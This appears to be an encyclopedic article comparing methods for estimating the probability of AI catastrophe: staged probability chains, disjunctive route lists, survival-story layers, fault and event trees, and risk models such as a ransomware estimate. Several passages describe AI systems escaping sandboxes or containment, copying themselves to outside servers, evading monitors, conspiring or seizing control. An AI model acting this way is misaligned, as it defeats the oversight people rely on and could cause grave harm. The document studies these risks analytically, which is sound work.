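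Carlsmith replied that estimating the chance of a good future would bring in too many other issues, including the misuse of safe AI systems and dangers unrelated to AI. But he agreed that a state in which nobody deploys disempowering systems is important and that his report could have stressed it more. Lifland answered that even someone interested only in obvious catastrophes has to consider which states are stable. Although he disliked the framing, he gave his own figures for the six premises: 65, 90, 75, 90, 80 and 95 percent. These multiply to 30 percent, six times Carlsmith's answer.

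### The five stages of Bentham's Bulldog

The dispute returned in early 2026, when Matthew Adelstein, who blogs as Bentham's Bulldog, reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. His review, *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, listed five things that could prevent a takeover by misaligned AI, meaning AI whose aims conflict with human interests. He gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones had failed.

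| What could prevent catastrophe | Chance that it does | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training makes them safe enough | 70% | 27% |
| Researchers find better methods in time | 70% | 8.1% |
| A near miss leads people to shut them down | 60% | 3.2% |
| The systems are unable to defeat humanity | 20% | 2.6% |

On 20 January Adelstein raised the chance that a superintelligence could defeat humanity from 70 to 80 percent, after learning that advanced models might soon run on an ordinary computer instead of in a data centre. This raised the total from about 2.3 to 2.6 percent. He separately put the chance that AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways at about 8 percent. He called it insane for the world to run even a 2.6 percent risk.

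Adelstein denied committing the multiple-stage fallacy. He argued that in Silver's forecast, clearing the first three hurdles made the rest very likely, whereas AI systems could be misaligned and give no warning but still be unable to kill everyone. He added that people make the opposite mistake when they forget to multiply the many probabilities on which an argument depends. The host of the podcast Doom Debates still challenged the estimate as a possible case of the fallacy in the February 2026 episode *His P(Doom) Is Only 2.6%*.

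Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares also works, wrote a much longer reply. He accepted that reasoning in stages is sometimes useful and that Adelstein avoided the crudest errors, but accused him of all three of the faults Yudkowsky had described. He criticized Adelstein's remark that an "outside view" of each step, a judgement from general experience instead of the details of the case, leaves a lot of uncertainty. Harms imagined someone estimating humanity's chance of surviving superintelligence one year at a time for a century. A 99 percent chance of surviving each year sounds like a modest outside view, yet it implies a 63 percent chance of extinction. Vague caution about each step makes survival look unlikely when the steps are years that humanity must survive, just as it makes catastrophe look unlikely when the steps are Adelstein's stages.

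The rest of his reply, *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, goes through the individual stages. Harms found that Adelstein's hopes for better methods relied on the same techniques as his hopes for ordinary training, namely rewarding good behaviour and reading the model's written reasoning. By the third stage those techniques have already failed, so they deserve less weight there. Harms suggested merging the two stages into one with a 91 percent chance of success. This leaves the total unchanged, since two successive 30 percent chances of failure multiply to 9 percent, but someone who would accept 70 percent twice might find 91 percent too high. If they settled on 75 percent for the merged stage, the total would rise to 7.2 percent.

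A commenter pointed out that Harms had criticized only one technique, training on human ratings of a model's answers, when Adelstein probably meant all current training methods. Harms conceded that this might undermine much of his case against the second stage. But the broader reading also makes the third stage harder to defend, because it leaves fewer other methods to try.

Harms then broke the near-miss stage into five steps. An AI system has to do something frightening, people have to notice, they have to unite against it, they have to win, and they have to keep the technology banned more or less permanently. If each step has an 80 percent chance, the chance of all five is 33 percent instead of Adelstein's 60, which would raise his total to 4.4 percent. Harms was using the method he was criticising, so a defender of Adelstein could object, as usual, that a public frightened enough to unite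 would also be more likely to win and to keep the ban. Still, the exercise follows Soares's recommendation to make the routes to safety meet as many conditions as the route to disaster.

He also named ways humanity could lose that the five stages leave out. Even if most systems are safe, a single rogue one might hold humanity hostage with a weapon that nobody can defend against. People might also gradually lose out to AI competitors without any attack. Adelstein's separate 8 percent figure allows for some dangers outside the chain, but the 2.6 percent figure alone does not.

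Harms preferred two stages, whether people build superintelligence and, if they do, whether it turns out fine. He would count a shutdown after a warning partly under the first stage, because the book argues only that everyone dies if someone builds superintelligence, and its authors hope for a ban. On Adelstein's figures, the risk once such systems exist would be 7.2 percent if nobody ever shut them down. That is well above his headline number but far below the near-certainty he was arguing against.

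Most of the remaining gap comes from a disagreement about training. Adelstein thinks today's models are friendly and expects the methods that made them friendly to keep working. Harms thinks they only look friendly because they are too weak to do real harm, and he called this disagreement the hardest part of the dispute to resolve. If the chance that training and research make superintelligence safe were 50 percent instead of 91 percent, Adelstein's chain would give 14 percent with its other figures unchanged.

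## The case for counting many paths, and the charge that it gives answers that are too high

Carlsmith multiplies the probabilities of the steps that lead to catastrophe. Soares thinks survival is the outcome that requires a series of steps, because most possible futures end in ruin and only a few in survival. In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), he put the chance of ruin "in our lifetimes" above 90 percent. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most kinds of intellectual work. His figure covers only AGI that acts against its makers' intentions, not deliberate misuse.

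Soares wrote the essay because people kept telling him that the catastrophe he expected seemed to require an unlikely series of events. He replied that survival requires one, and listed about fifteen things that have to go right. Some concern the state of the world. There must be a way to use an early, controllable AGI to prevent others from destroying the world, a leading organisation must know of it and have time to use it, and governments must not get in the way. On the technical side, researchers must foresee every lethal problem early enough to solve it, and do much of the work before they have an AGI to study. The rest concern the organisation that builds AGI first. Its managers must tell real solutions from fake ones under great pressure, and its staff must notice warning signs and not leak the technology.

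Soares calls ruin "disjunctive" because, roughly, any one of these failures is enough to cause it. He doesn't give the items separate probabilities, but such a list could lead to his conclusion. If fifteen independent conditions each had an 86 percent chance of being met, the chance of meeting them all would be 10 percent, so someone fairly hopeful about every item could still expect ruin. His earlier three-condition example for Carlsmith, which left a 22.5 percent chance of survival, works the same way.

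### Lists of routes

Kaj Sotala's *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (2016) lists routes to catastrophe directly, in reply to critics who said that fears about AI depend on a series of events that must all happen. It describes four ways an AI could gain a decisive advantage over humanity, and blocking one would leave the others open. First, someone might work out how to run general intelligence on computers that are already plentiful, so that thousands or millions of copies appear at once. Second, machines might design ever faster machines. Third, they might design ever smarter ones. Fourth, people might hand over work little by little until AI systems control large parts of society.

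Sotala extended the list in a book chapter, *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (2019), which he had summarised in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (2018). He thought discussion had focused too much on one story, in which a superintelligent AI escapes from its creators and takes over the world. Critics could fairly object that this story contained many specific details. But an AI might need only one dangerous skill, such as biological warfare or manipulating people. It might not need to escape either, because its owners could release it for profit, or follow its advice so faithfully that it was effectively in charge. An AI with a poor chance of success might still attack early, in case a rival AI acted first.

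His summary table lists nine sources of dangerous capability and nine ways for an AI to gain autonomy. There may be one AI or several, and their advantage may be "decisive" (enough for world domination) or "major" (enough for a catastrophe, which he defines as an event that might kill at least ten million people). These options alone allow 324 combinations. If each had an independent 1 percent chance of occurring, the chance of at least one occurring would be 96 percent.

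Sotala does no such calculation, and it would be a mistake, because every combination requires both a dangerous capability and the freedom to use it. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that some AI gains such a capability by any of the nine means, and a 50 percent chance that it then gains autonomy by any of the nine ways. The total probability of all 324 combinations is then at most 15 percent. Sotala's alternatives are still useful when multiplying the probabilities of stages, since an analyst who considered only escape would underestimate the chance of autonomy. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *conjunctive vs disjunctive risk models* treats both kinds of model as simplifications, since a disaster might happen if two conditions hold together or if a third holds alone.

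Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, made a newer list in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026). It has five families of bad outcome:

- people using AI to cause a catastrophe
- AI systems escaping human control
- a few people seizing power
- authoritarian countries gaining the upper hand over democracies
- a "hot mess", in which many smaller problems combine

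Barak says that the families overlap, and he thinks the hot mess is the most likely if things go badly. In his example, job losses turn the public against AI and slow the building of data centres. Terrorists then use AI in an attack, the US government restricts new models, and the United States and China begin a secret race that tempts one of them to strike first. This route is itself a long chain of steps, built partly from milder versions of the other four.

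Barak also warns that blocking one route can open another. Restricting powerful models to a few trusted users might prevent misuse but help those users seize power. Suppose misuse and a seizure of power each have an independent 10 percent chance, so the chance of at least one is 19 percent. If the restriction halves the first risk but raises the second to 14 percent, the combined chance falls only to 18.3 percent. An analyst who counted the drop in misuse but ignored the higher risk of a seizure of power would expect 14.5 percent. Despite his list, Barak describes himself as an optimist who thinks the outcome will more likely than not be very good.

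Separate routes may also share a final step. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), by Mikołaj and Krzysztof Sienicki, discusses misaligned AI, human misuse, organisational failures and competition between developers. A disaster that begins in any of these ways becomes an existential catastrophe only if people also fail to preserve or restore what they need for a viable future. If many routes gave a combined 50 percent chance of a global disaster, and 20 percent of such disasters were beyond recovery, the chance of an existential catastrophe by this path would be 10 percent. The Sienickis add a separate term for a gradual and permanent loss of human influence, which needs no prior disaster. They decline to give a combined probability for their four routes, because competition can weaken safeguards, organisational failures can give AI systems more access, and misuse can involve autonomous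 systems.

Analysts can avoid double counting by choosing categories that don't overlap. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch, 2025) sorts extinctions first by whether anyone intended to kill humanity and, if so, by whether the intention lay with a state, another institution, an individual or the AI itself. An analyst who assigned each imagined extinction to just one category could add the categories' probabilities, but would have to get those probabilities from elsewhere.

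### The reverse multiple-stage fallacy

Path counting can exaggerate a risk, much as stage multiplication can understate it. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares criticised how the total probability drifts upward in Carlsmith's list of ways to survive, and the same criticism applies to a list of ways to die. If each of *n* independent routes has a 50 percent chance of leading to catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is (2ⁿ − 1)/2ⁿ, which for six routes is 63/64, or 98.4 percent.

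Few people would give every route even odds, but smaller exaggerations also add up.

| Number of independent routes | Total if each is 1% | Total if each is 5% | Total if each is 20% | Total if each is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3% | 14% | 49% | 87.5% |
| 6 | 6% | 26% | 74% | 98.4% |
| 10 | 10% | 40% | 89% | 99.9% |

If ten independent routes to catastrophe each have a 1 percent chance, the total risk is about 10 percent. An analyst who thinks it reckless to put any route below 5 percent will get about 40 percent instead. Some critics call this a "reverse multiple-stage fallacy". It is harder to catch than the original fallacy because people seldom write out the numbers. They say that the case for catastrophe is disjunctive and leave the listener to imagine a high total. A long list of routes makes the total too high only if the individual probabilities are too high or the analyst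 ignores how the routes overlap.

The same problem arises when someone lists conditions for survival. Pessimists often argue that safety methods tested on weak AI systems will fail on strong ones. People can correct a system's faults while it is weaker than they are, but may get no second chance once it is stronger. The pessimists reason that if two dozen things change between the two situations, people will surely get at least one wrong.

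Suppose, however, that the methods have a 90 percent chance of continuing to work. Someone who split this into 24 conditions and gave each a generous-sounding 95 percent would get 0.95²⁴, or 29 percent. To get 90 percent, they would have to give each condition about 99.6 percent. Hardly anyone would give such high estimates for all 24, so the long list makes a likely success look unlikely.

Image generators can make pleasing pictures, even though they have to learn what hands look like, what birds look like, which colours go together and a great deal else. Someone could once have used similar reasoning to argue that computers would never manage this. They do because the tasks are related, and a system that learns one well tends to learn the others. But the early generators drew badly, and developers could keep improving them because a bad picture does no harm. The pessimists are worried about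 a failure that leaves nobody able to try again.

A developer's record gives some evidence of whether its engineers would prevent a fatal problem. Their successful repairs are little evidence of this if they discovered each past problem only after it had caused trouble. Engineers who had repeatedly foreseen problems would deserve more confidence.

### Does human competence link the conditions?

Soares anticipated the charge that he was committing the multiple-stage fallacy in reverse. He agreed that his conditions for survival are correlated, mainly through how competent humanity is, so the chance of survival is higher than the product of the separate chances. He also conceded that listing more problems can't push the chance of survival below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence, but he thinks he is unlikely to be wrong about that.

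Some invented numbers show how much difference this makes. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that humanity proves competent, in which case each of fifteen conditions has a 99 percent chance of being met. Otherwise each has a 50 percent chance. On average, each condition has a 65 percent chance, and multiplying fifteen such averages puts survival at about 0.15 percent. Working through the two cases separately gives a very different answer:

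0.3 × 0.99¹⁵ + 0.7 × 0.5¹⁵ ≈ 0.26

Almost all of that 26 percent comes from the case where humanity proves competent. Shortening the list from fifteen conditions to five would raise the figure only to 31 percent, while halving the chance of competence would cut it to 13 percent. Someone using this model would put ruin above 90 percent only if they thought humanity had less than about a 12 percent chance of proving competent.

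Soares's reply therefore answers the charge of bad arithmetic, but it leaves the long list providing much less support than it seemed to. His conclusion now depends largely on one judgement about humanity's competence. He acknowledges that his argument would fail if humanity rapidly became much more competent about AGI than it seems to be about everything else.

His main evidence is the American response to COVID-19. By his account, the federal government banned private testing, confiscated protective equipment that states had bought and warned people not to use such equipment. He also thinks that only a tiny part of the AI field works on making AGI safe, and that most of that work doesn't address the lethal problems. These are reasons for concern, but a few examples can't establish a probability as low as 12 percent. Barak contrasts the quick reaction to the same pandemic with the slow reaction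 to climate change, and concludes that societies can respond at very different speeds.

A badly run world might also survive if making AI safe turns out to be easy. Adding a 20 percent chance of that to the example, whether or not humanity is competent, would raise the chance of survival from 26 to 41 percent. Soares leaves some room for this by allowing that his whole model might be wrong, and that people might find a way around the problem, such as copying human brains into computers before anyone builds AGI. He is pessimistic about the alternatives he knows of.

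Some of his conditions may also be optional. He acknowledges that a good enough technical solution might make up for a badly run organisation or poor international coordination. Suppose the world, the technical work and the leading organisation each have an independent 50 percent chance of being in good order. The chance of survival is then 12.5 percent if all three are required, and 50 percent if any two are enough.

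A commenter called titotal pointed out that Soares assumes, without listing it as a premise, that an early rogue AI would defeat humanity. If there were a 90 percent chance of a rogue AI but only an 80 percent chance that it would win, the risk would be 72 percent. Rob Bensinger, who helped edit the essay, replied that human intelligence is a low bar. AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go, needed about three days to surpass what people had learned in 2,500 years. Bensinger called this a strong hint about what AI could do in science, though not proof. But it is much easier to outdo people at a game than in a conflict with all of humanity, because a game has fixed rules and a program can practise it millions of times without risk.

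### Survival stories

The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, also start from survival, but they ask what could save humanity instead of what must go right. They consider a simple argument: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either claim is false, which could happen in four main ways:

- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers stop AI from becoming powerful enough.
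- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- **Alignment:** powerful AI systems have goals that don't lead them to destroy humanity.
- **Oversight:** people can reliably detect and disable the systems that do have such goals.

The philosophers compare these four layers of protection to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, and disaster gets through only where the holes line up. They estimate the risk by multiplying together each layer's chance of failing, given that the earlier ones have failed. In a table, they work through the views of five imaginary people.

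| View | Technical plateau works | Cultural plateau works | Alignment works | Oversight works | Humanity is destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

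The pessimist's estimate of the chance of destruction is 6,561 times the strong optimist's. Cappelen and colleagues mistakenly apply that factor to survival, where the two estimates differ only about threefold. They also describe a hesitant pessimist, who gives each layer a 5 to 25 percent chance of working. They put the resulting risk at roughly 24 to 81 percent, but the lower figure should be 32 percent, since the chance that all four layers fail is then 0.75⁴, or about 0.32.

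Their method multiplies the probabilities of successive stages, as Adelstein's five-part estimate did, and treats the failure of each layer of protection as a stage. If each of the four layers has a 50 percent chance of failing, the risk is about 6 percent, which is the downward drift that Soares complained about. If each has a 90 percent chance, the risk is about 66 percent.

The two approaches differ in which claims a cautious reader is likely to doubt. Doubting the steps toward disaster lowers Carlsmith's estimate of the risk, whereas doubting the stories of survival raises the estimate from Cappelen and colleagues. They intend this, and say that their approach puts the burden of proof on people who doubt the risk. Optimists do rely on assumptions about the future that they ought to defend. But the rules of probability don't put the burden of proof on either side, and a reader who finds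 all four survival stories speculative may find the stories of destruction equally speculative.

From these calculations, the philosophers conclude that the risk is significant, "say at least 5%". Someone who gives the two plateaus a combined 80 percent chance of saving humanity can keep the risk below 5 percent only by also thinking that alignment or oversight has more than a 75 percent chance of working if the plateaus fail. This is a fair test of consistency, but some people will pass it. Adelstein's figures imply a 97 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe if somebody builds superintelligent agents, so a critic who disputes his answer has to show that this figure is too high.

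Leaving out a way to survive makes this kind of estimate too high. Cappelen and colleagues mention several unusual possibilities, such as rival AI systems holding one another in check, and treat most of them as special cases of their four layers. They also suggest that readers could add a layer for other survival stories. If that layer had a 20 percent chance of saving humanity, the alignment fan's risk would fall from 21.6 to 17.3 percent.

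Their totals are also hard to compare with Carlsmith's because they count near-extinction and a severe loss of human autonomy as destruction, and because they look ahead a few thousand years, while he stopped at 2070. They look so far ahead that a ban on dangerous research would have to last for millennia to count as a success. They point out that nuclear accidents made reactors harder to build, but no such lesson has yet shaped a technology for a thousand years.

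The layers can also interfere with one another. In one of the philosophers' examples, a safety system stops an AI from destroying a small city in 2030. Because the city survives, nobody bans further research, and in 2040 a stronger AI gets past the same safety system and destroys humanity. In this case, better oversight made a cultural plateau less likely. Alignment and oversight may also fail together, since AI systems in conflict with people would be harder to control. An analyst who judged oversight by how well it works on friendly systems would underestimate the risk.

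Barak offers some evidence about that last layer: current models, he says, mostly fail by misunderstanding a task or pursuing it in the wrong way, rather than by secretly pursuing unrelated goals. He thinks this holds even though an OpenAI model has refuted an 80-year-old mathematical conjecture, which took long and careful planning. If so, one AI can monitor another with little danger that the two will conspire. He admits this could change as models become more capable. If oversight had a 70 percent chance of working instead of 40, the alignment fan's risk would fall to 10.8 percent. If the models did conspire and oversight never worked, it would rise to 36 percent.

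## The case for fault trees that map many failures at once

Stage multiplication follows one chain of steps, and path counting combines separate routes. A realistic account of AI catastrophe needs both, because each route is a chain and the chains often share steps. A fault tree shows all the routes and their shared steps in one diagram, so an analyst doesn't have to reduce them to a single list of stages or treat them as unrelated.

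### How to build a fault tree

The analyst begins with the outcome to avoid, which engineers call the top event, and asks what could directly cause it. An AND gate connects the causes to the top event if all of them must happen, and an OR gate connects them if any one is enough. The analyst then asks the same question about each cause until they reach basic events, which the tree doesn't break down further.

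Suppose the top event is that an AI system shuts down a regional power grid. Criminals might gain access to the system and get past its training to refuse harmful requests. Or the system might have harmful aims of its own and escape its sandbox, the restricted computing environment where it runs. In either case, the operator's monitoring must also fail, because otherwise it would stop the attack in time.

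- The grid shuts down (AND)
  - Monitoring fails: 0.1
  - An attack begins (OR)
    - Misuse (AND)
      - Criminals gain access: 0.2
      - Refusal training fails: 0.5
    - Rogue system (AND)
      - The system has harmful aims: 0.2
      - The sandbox fails: 0.5

The calculation starts at the bottom of the tree and works up. Each kind of attack has a probability of 0.2 × 0.5, or 10 percent. If the two are independent, the chance of at least one is 0.1 + 0.1 − 0.01, or 19 percent. Monitoring fails a tenth of the time, so the top event has a probability of 1.9 percent.

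A minimal cut set is a group of basic events that together cause the top event, but would not if any one of them were removed. This tree has two. One consists of criminal access, failed refusal training and failed monitoring, and the other of harmful aims, a failed sandbox and failed monitoring. Each set has a probability of 1 percent. Adding the two gives 2 percent, which is slightly too high because it counts cases where both sets occur twice.

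Monitoring appears in both cut sets, so halving its failure rate halves the total, to 0.95 percent. Halving the failure rate of refusal training lowers the total only to 1.45 percent. An analyst who looked only at the misuse chain would have thought the two improvements equally valuable.

An event tree runs in the opposite direction, starting with a first failure and branching forward according to whether each safeguard works. Suppose an AI agent tries to copy itself to an outside server. Monitoring detects 90 percent of such attempts, and staff stop 80 percent of those. The tree has three endings: staff stop the agent (72 percent), staff know about the attempt but act too late (18 percent), or nobody notices (10 percent). Carlsmith's six premises resemble a single path through an event tree. Drawing the other branches would show the near misses and smaller disasters that he leaves out by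 multiplying probabilities along one path. Engineers often use the two diagrams together, with a fault tree supplying the probability that a safeguard fails at one of the event tree's branches.

### Safeguards that fail together

Two safeguards that each fail 10 percent of the time will both fail 1 percent of the time if their failures are independent. But one event can disable both, which engineers call a common-cause failure. For example, a power cut might stop both the monitoring system and the switch staff would use to shut the AI down.

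A simple way to allow for this is the beta factor, written β, which is the share of each safeguard's failures that come from a cause they have in common. If each safeguard fails with probability q, then:

P(both fail) = βq + [(1 − β)q]²

The first term covers the shared failures, and the second covers the cases in which both fail for separate reasons. If q is 0.1 and a tenth of failures are shared, the formula gives 0.01 + 0.09², or about 1.8 percent, almost double the 1 percent risk if all failures were independent.

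It matters far more when the safeguards are good.

| Each safeguard fails | Both fail if independent | Both fail if a tenth of failures are shared | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 1.8% | 1.8 times |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.11% | 11 times |
| 0.1% | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 101 times |

*Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws lessons from the Large Hadron Collider, makes the same point with a similar formula. It recommends safeguards that measure different things or use different technologies, signal paths or power sources. At the collider, for example, electrical measurements may reveal a fault in a magnet's power supply before the particle beam moves much, and other instruments can detect the beam if it then strays. By the same reasoning, two AI monitors built from the same language model probably share many blind spots, so a company might do better to pair one of them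 with fixed rules about network traffic.

In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), the philosopher Leonard Dung and the computer scientist Florian Mai apply this idea to AI safety research. They imagine ten safety techniques that each fail 10 percent of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If the failures are perfectly correlated, all ten fail together 10 percent of the time, and using all ten is no safer than using one. Even if only a tenth of each technique's failures come from a cause that defeats all ten, the chance of total failure is about 1 percent, a hundred million times the independent figure.

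They then compared seven real techniques, including training on human ratings and having two AI systems debate in front of a human judge, against seven conditions that might defeat them. These conditions include a sudden jump in AI capabilities and developers being unwilling to accept the drawbacks of safety, such as a less capable product. They tentatively concluded that the techniques share many of these weaknesses but also differ noticeably. The comparison was theoretical and gives no value for β, but it supports their advice that researchers should often prefer a less reliable technique with unusual weaknesses to a more reliable one that fails in the same conditions as the rest.

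Prevention and recovery can also fail for the same reason. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that society may rely on the same institutions and infrastructure for both. A disaster that began because governments had stopped functioning would be harder to recover from than an average one, so that route should have a higher probability of failed recovery.

### Barrett and Baum's tree of superintelligence catastrophe

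In *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016), Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute drew a much larger tree for AI. They consider a scenario with five steps. First, people build a "seed AI" that can improve its own software or hardware. It then goes through a "takeoff", producing more and more intelligent successors. The takeoff results in at least one superintelligence, an AI significantly more intelligent than people in all respects. The superintelligence gains enough of an advantage to dominate the world, then uses that advantage to cause a global catastrophe.

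The tree turns this story into six conditions, joined by AND:

- A takeoff to superintelligence is possible.
- Someone creates a seed AI.
- Containment fails.
- Human attempts to give the AI safe goals fail.
- The AI doesn't make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters it from acting on unsafe goals.

Some of these have alternatives beneath them. For instance, a seed AI might have a new design or copy a whole human brain. New designs include an AI with roughly human-level general intelligence, a specialist in AI research that is otherwise less able than a person, and a system based partly on the brain. Copying a brain has its own AND gate, because it requires scanning the brain, turning the scan into a digital model and running the model. Several branches also have a catch-all entry for possibilities that Barrett and Baum didn't think of.

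A fault tree doesn't remove the biases that come from giving every item a cautious probability. These probabilities still push the total down at an AND gate and up at an OR gate, and there is no reason to expect the errors to cancel in a tree that contains both.

The choice between an AND gate and an OR gate can matter more than any probability in a fault tree. Barrett and Baum describe the containment condition in two incompatible ways. They first write that containment fails if either the limits on takeoff or the containment of the resulting superintelligence fails, but then restate this as requiring the AI both to take off and to escape containment. If each failure has an independent 50 percent chance, the chance that containment fails is 75 percent under the first version and 25 percent under the second, so the total risk is three times higher under the first. The second version fits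 their definition of containment better, since it lets either safeguard alone prevent the AI from gaining its advantage. Readers can find this mistake only because Barrett and Baum set out their logic explicitly.

Elsewhere, Barrett and Baum are unsure which gate to use and mark it "AND/OR?". They list four kinds of safety measure that developers might build into a seed AI, such as giving it safe goals and keeping those goals the same as it improves. Any one measure might be enough, or all four might be necessary. If each has an independent 20 percent chance of failing, safety fails 0.16 percent of the time when one success is enough and 59 percent of the time when all four must succeed. Barrett and Baum suggest assigning a probability to each version. At even odds, the average chance of failure is about 30 percent, but that figure depends almost entirely on how likely the analyst thinks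 it is that all four measures are necessary.

They gave no probabilities for any of the events, because many were too uncertain and rigorous estimates would have required much more research. They hoped that others would add numbers carefully, and thought the tree was already useful for communicating the risk, deciding which early signs to watch for and finding places to intervene. For example, a board that reviews risky research might be good at stopping large projects to imitate the brain but poor at stopping an AI that emerged from existing computer networks.

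The tree covers only part of what other analysts mean by AI catastrophe. It requires an AI that improves itself until it is superintelligent, so it leaves out mass harm caused by people using weaker systems. Barrett and Baum also assume, for the sake of the model, that losing control of humanity's future isn't a catastrophe in itself, while Carlsmith thought it was 95 percent likely to be one. A probability calculated from this tree would therefore measure something different from his 5 percent estimate.

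### Risk models since 2025

Developers now have a regulatory reason to build models of this kind. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls on companies that sign it to carry out "systemic risk modelling", which means working out how an AI model could lead to large-scale harm, and "systemic risk estimation", which means judging how likely and severe that harm would be. This applies to providers of the most advanced models, those that the EU's AI Act classes as posing systemic risk. Jackson and colleagues point out that the Code calls for "state of the art" methods without defining them, and that experts don't agree on which methods qualify.

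*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, by Wisakanto and colleagues, offers one candidate framework. It adapts probabilistic risk assessment, which engineers use to estimate accident rates at nuclear plants. Assessors start from a list of the system's capabilities, its knowledge, what its surroundings allow it to do and the parts of society it could affect, rather than from a few familiar disaster stories. They ask how each item might contribute to harm, then trace routes forward from the system to society and backward from possible harms to the system. Finally, they place likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude.

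When evidence is scarce, giving a range is more honest than giving an exact figure, but multiplying ranges produces a very wide range. If each of three steps has a probability known only to within a factor of ten, the highest possible product is a thousand times the lowest.

The research organisation SaferAI favours modelling specific scenarios in more detail. Its review of the available methods, *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), argues that AI companies mostly measure what their models can do, which is only one input to a risk estimate. An analyst must also consider who would use a capability, against whom, and how harm would follow. The review found that all five industries it examined, from nuclear power to finance, combine probabilities with fixed requirements for events they consider unacceptable. Touzet and colleagues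 want AI regulation to do the same, but admit that nobody can yet offer firm guarantees about systems whose inner workings are so hard to understand.

Other researchers prefer Bayesian networks, diagrams in which arrows link events or conditions that affect one another's probability. In a network, a cause can make an event somewhat more likely, whereas at a gate in a standard fault tree, a given combination of causes either produces the event or doesn't. Analysts can also use a network to reason backward from new evidence. The earlier example of competent and incompetent governments was a small Bayesian network in which a trillion-dollar failure was evidence of incompetence.

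Jackson and colleagues describe one such proposal, which some of them had helped to write, for AI-assisted cyberattacks. It is meant to estimate the probability that a threat has crossed a set limit, and that estimate could trigger a response such as a pause in deployment. The network includes defences, so it can show how they change the risk. The method becomes demanding as networks grow, because an event with ten yes-or-no causes can need 1,024 probabilities, one for each combination. Standard networks also can't contain loops, so they are poor at representing attackers and defenders who keep responding to each other.

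In September 2026, Jackson and colleagues published the questions left open by their workshop of 22 experts. The experts hadn't agreed on which type of diagram suits which risk, or how much detail to include. Many doubted that extra detail was worthwhile when the evidence was so thin, because detail can make a guess look precise. Most current models also show a single moment, although defences and attack methods change from month to month. Cybersecurity analysts have a standard list of the steps in an attack, but there is no equivalent for biological weapons or loss of control.

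A whole risk model is hard to check without past catastrophes to compare it with, so workshop participants suggested testing parts of it instead. For example, researchers could measure how much an AI system helps novice hackers with a particular task and compare the result with the risk model's estimate for that step. Participants also expected to need several models of the same risk. Two models might give very different estimates of the expected damage but identify the same safeguard as the one that would reduce it most, which would help someone choose between safeguards.

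### A model with numbers

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, SaferAI and its collaborators (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) estimate the yearly damage from each of nine kinds of cyberattack. They multiply the number of attackers by the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does.

Their most carefully studied example is ransomware, in which criminals lock a company's files, steal its data and demand payment. The attackers are groups of about ten people, and the victims are companies with 75 to 250 employees. The model assumes that, without help from AI, about ten such groups each make about 200 attempts a year, or about 2,000 in total.

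The figure of ten groups is itself the product of several estimates. Murray and colleagues start with about 200 groups of the right size and skill. They assume that 40 percent attack companies of this size, that 40 percent of those both lock and steal data, and that 29 percent of the remainder break in through a software flaw. That leaves nine groups, which they round to ten. They took the percentages from different sources and multiplied them as if they were independent. If groups skilled enough to lock and steal data are also more likely to exploit software flaws, ten is too low. They give a plausible range of 1 to 40.

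To estimate an attack's chance of success, they divide it into steps using ATT&CK, a standard list of 14 kinds of action that hackers take, such as gaining entry and moving through a network. The attack succeeds only if every included step does. A step may offer several techniques, joined by an AND gate, an OR gate, or a CHOICE gate, which applies when the attacker has time to try only one. If two independent techniques work 50 and 30 percent of the time, an OR gate gives a 65 percent chance of success, while a CHOICE gate gives at most 50 percent. They considered a detailed tree for a typical company network but rejected it because networks vary too much and the tree would have required too many estimates. The resulting model is mostly a chain of steps with a few branches.

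Experts judged each step assuming the attacker had succeeded at the one before. This is the same as assuming success at all the earlier steps only if nobody can succeed at a step without completing every step before it. The experts also based their estimates on how well the attacker's AI system scores on tests of hacking skill, so a stronger system raises the probability of several steps at once. Using these scores follows Carlsmith's advice to make an underlying factor explicit when it links several premises.

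Nine cybersecurity experts made estimates for the ransomware model, discussed them and then revised them. This was slow because each expert had to make about 50 estimates. For the other eight models, Murray and colleagues replaced the experts with a language model playing five different specialists, and had one human expert check for implausible answers.

In seven of the nine models, the AI systems available in autumn 2025 increased the expected damage. AI systems able to solve all the test problems increased it further. None of the four quantities alone explained the increase across all nine models.

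These results depend heavily on who made the estimates. In the ransomware model, the simulated experts' probabilities were on average within 6 percent of the humans', but their estimates of other quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 percent lower. When these estimates were multiplied together, the increase in total risk was in some cases more than ten times as large with the humans' estimates as with the simulated experts'. Most of the nine results may therefore be too low.

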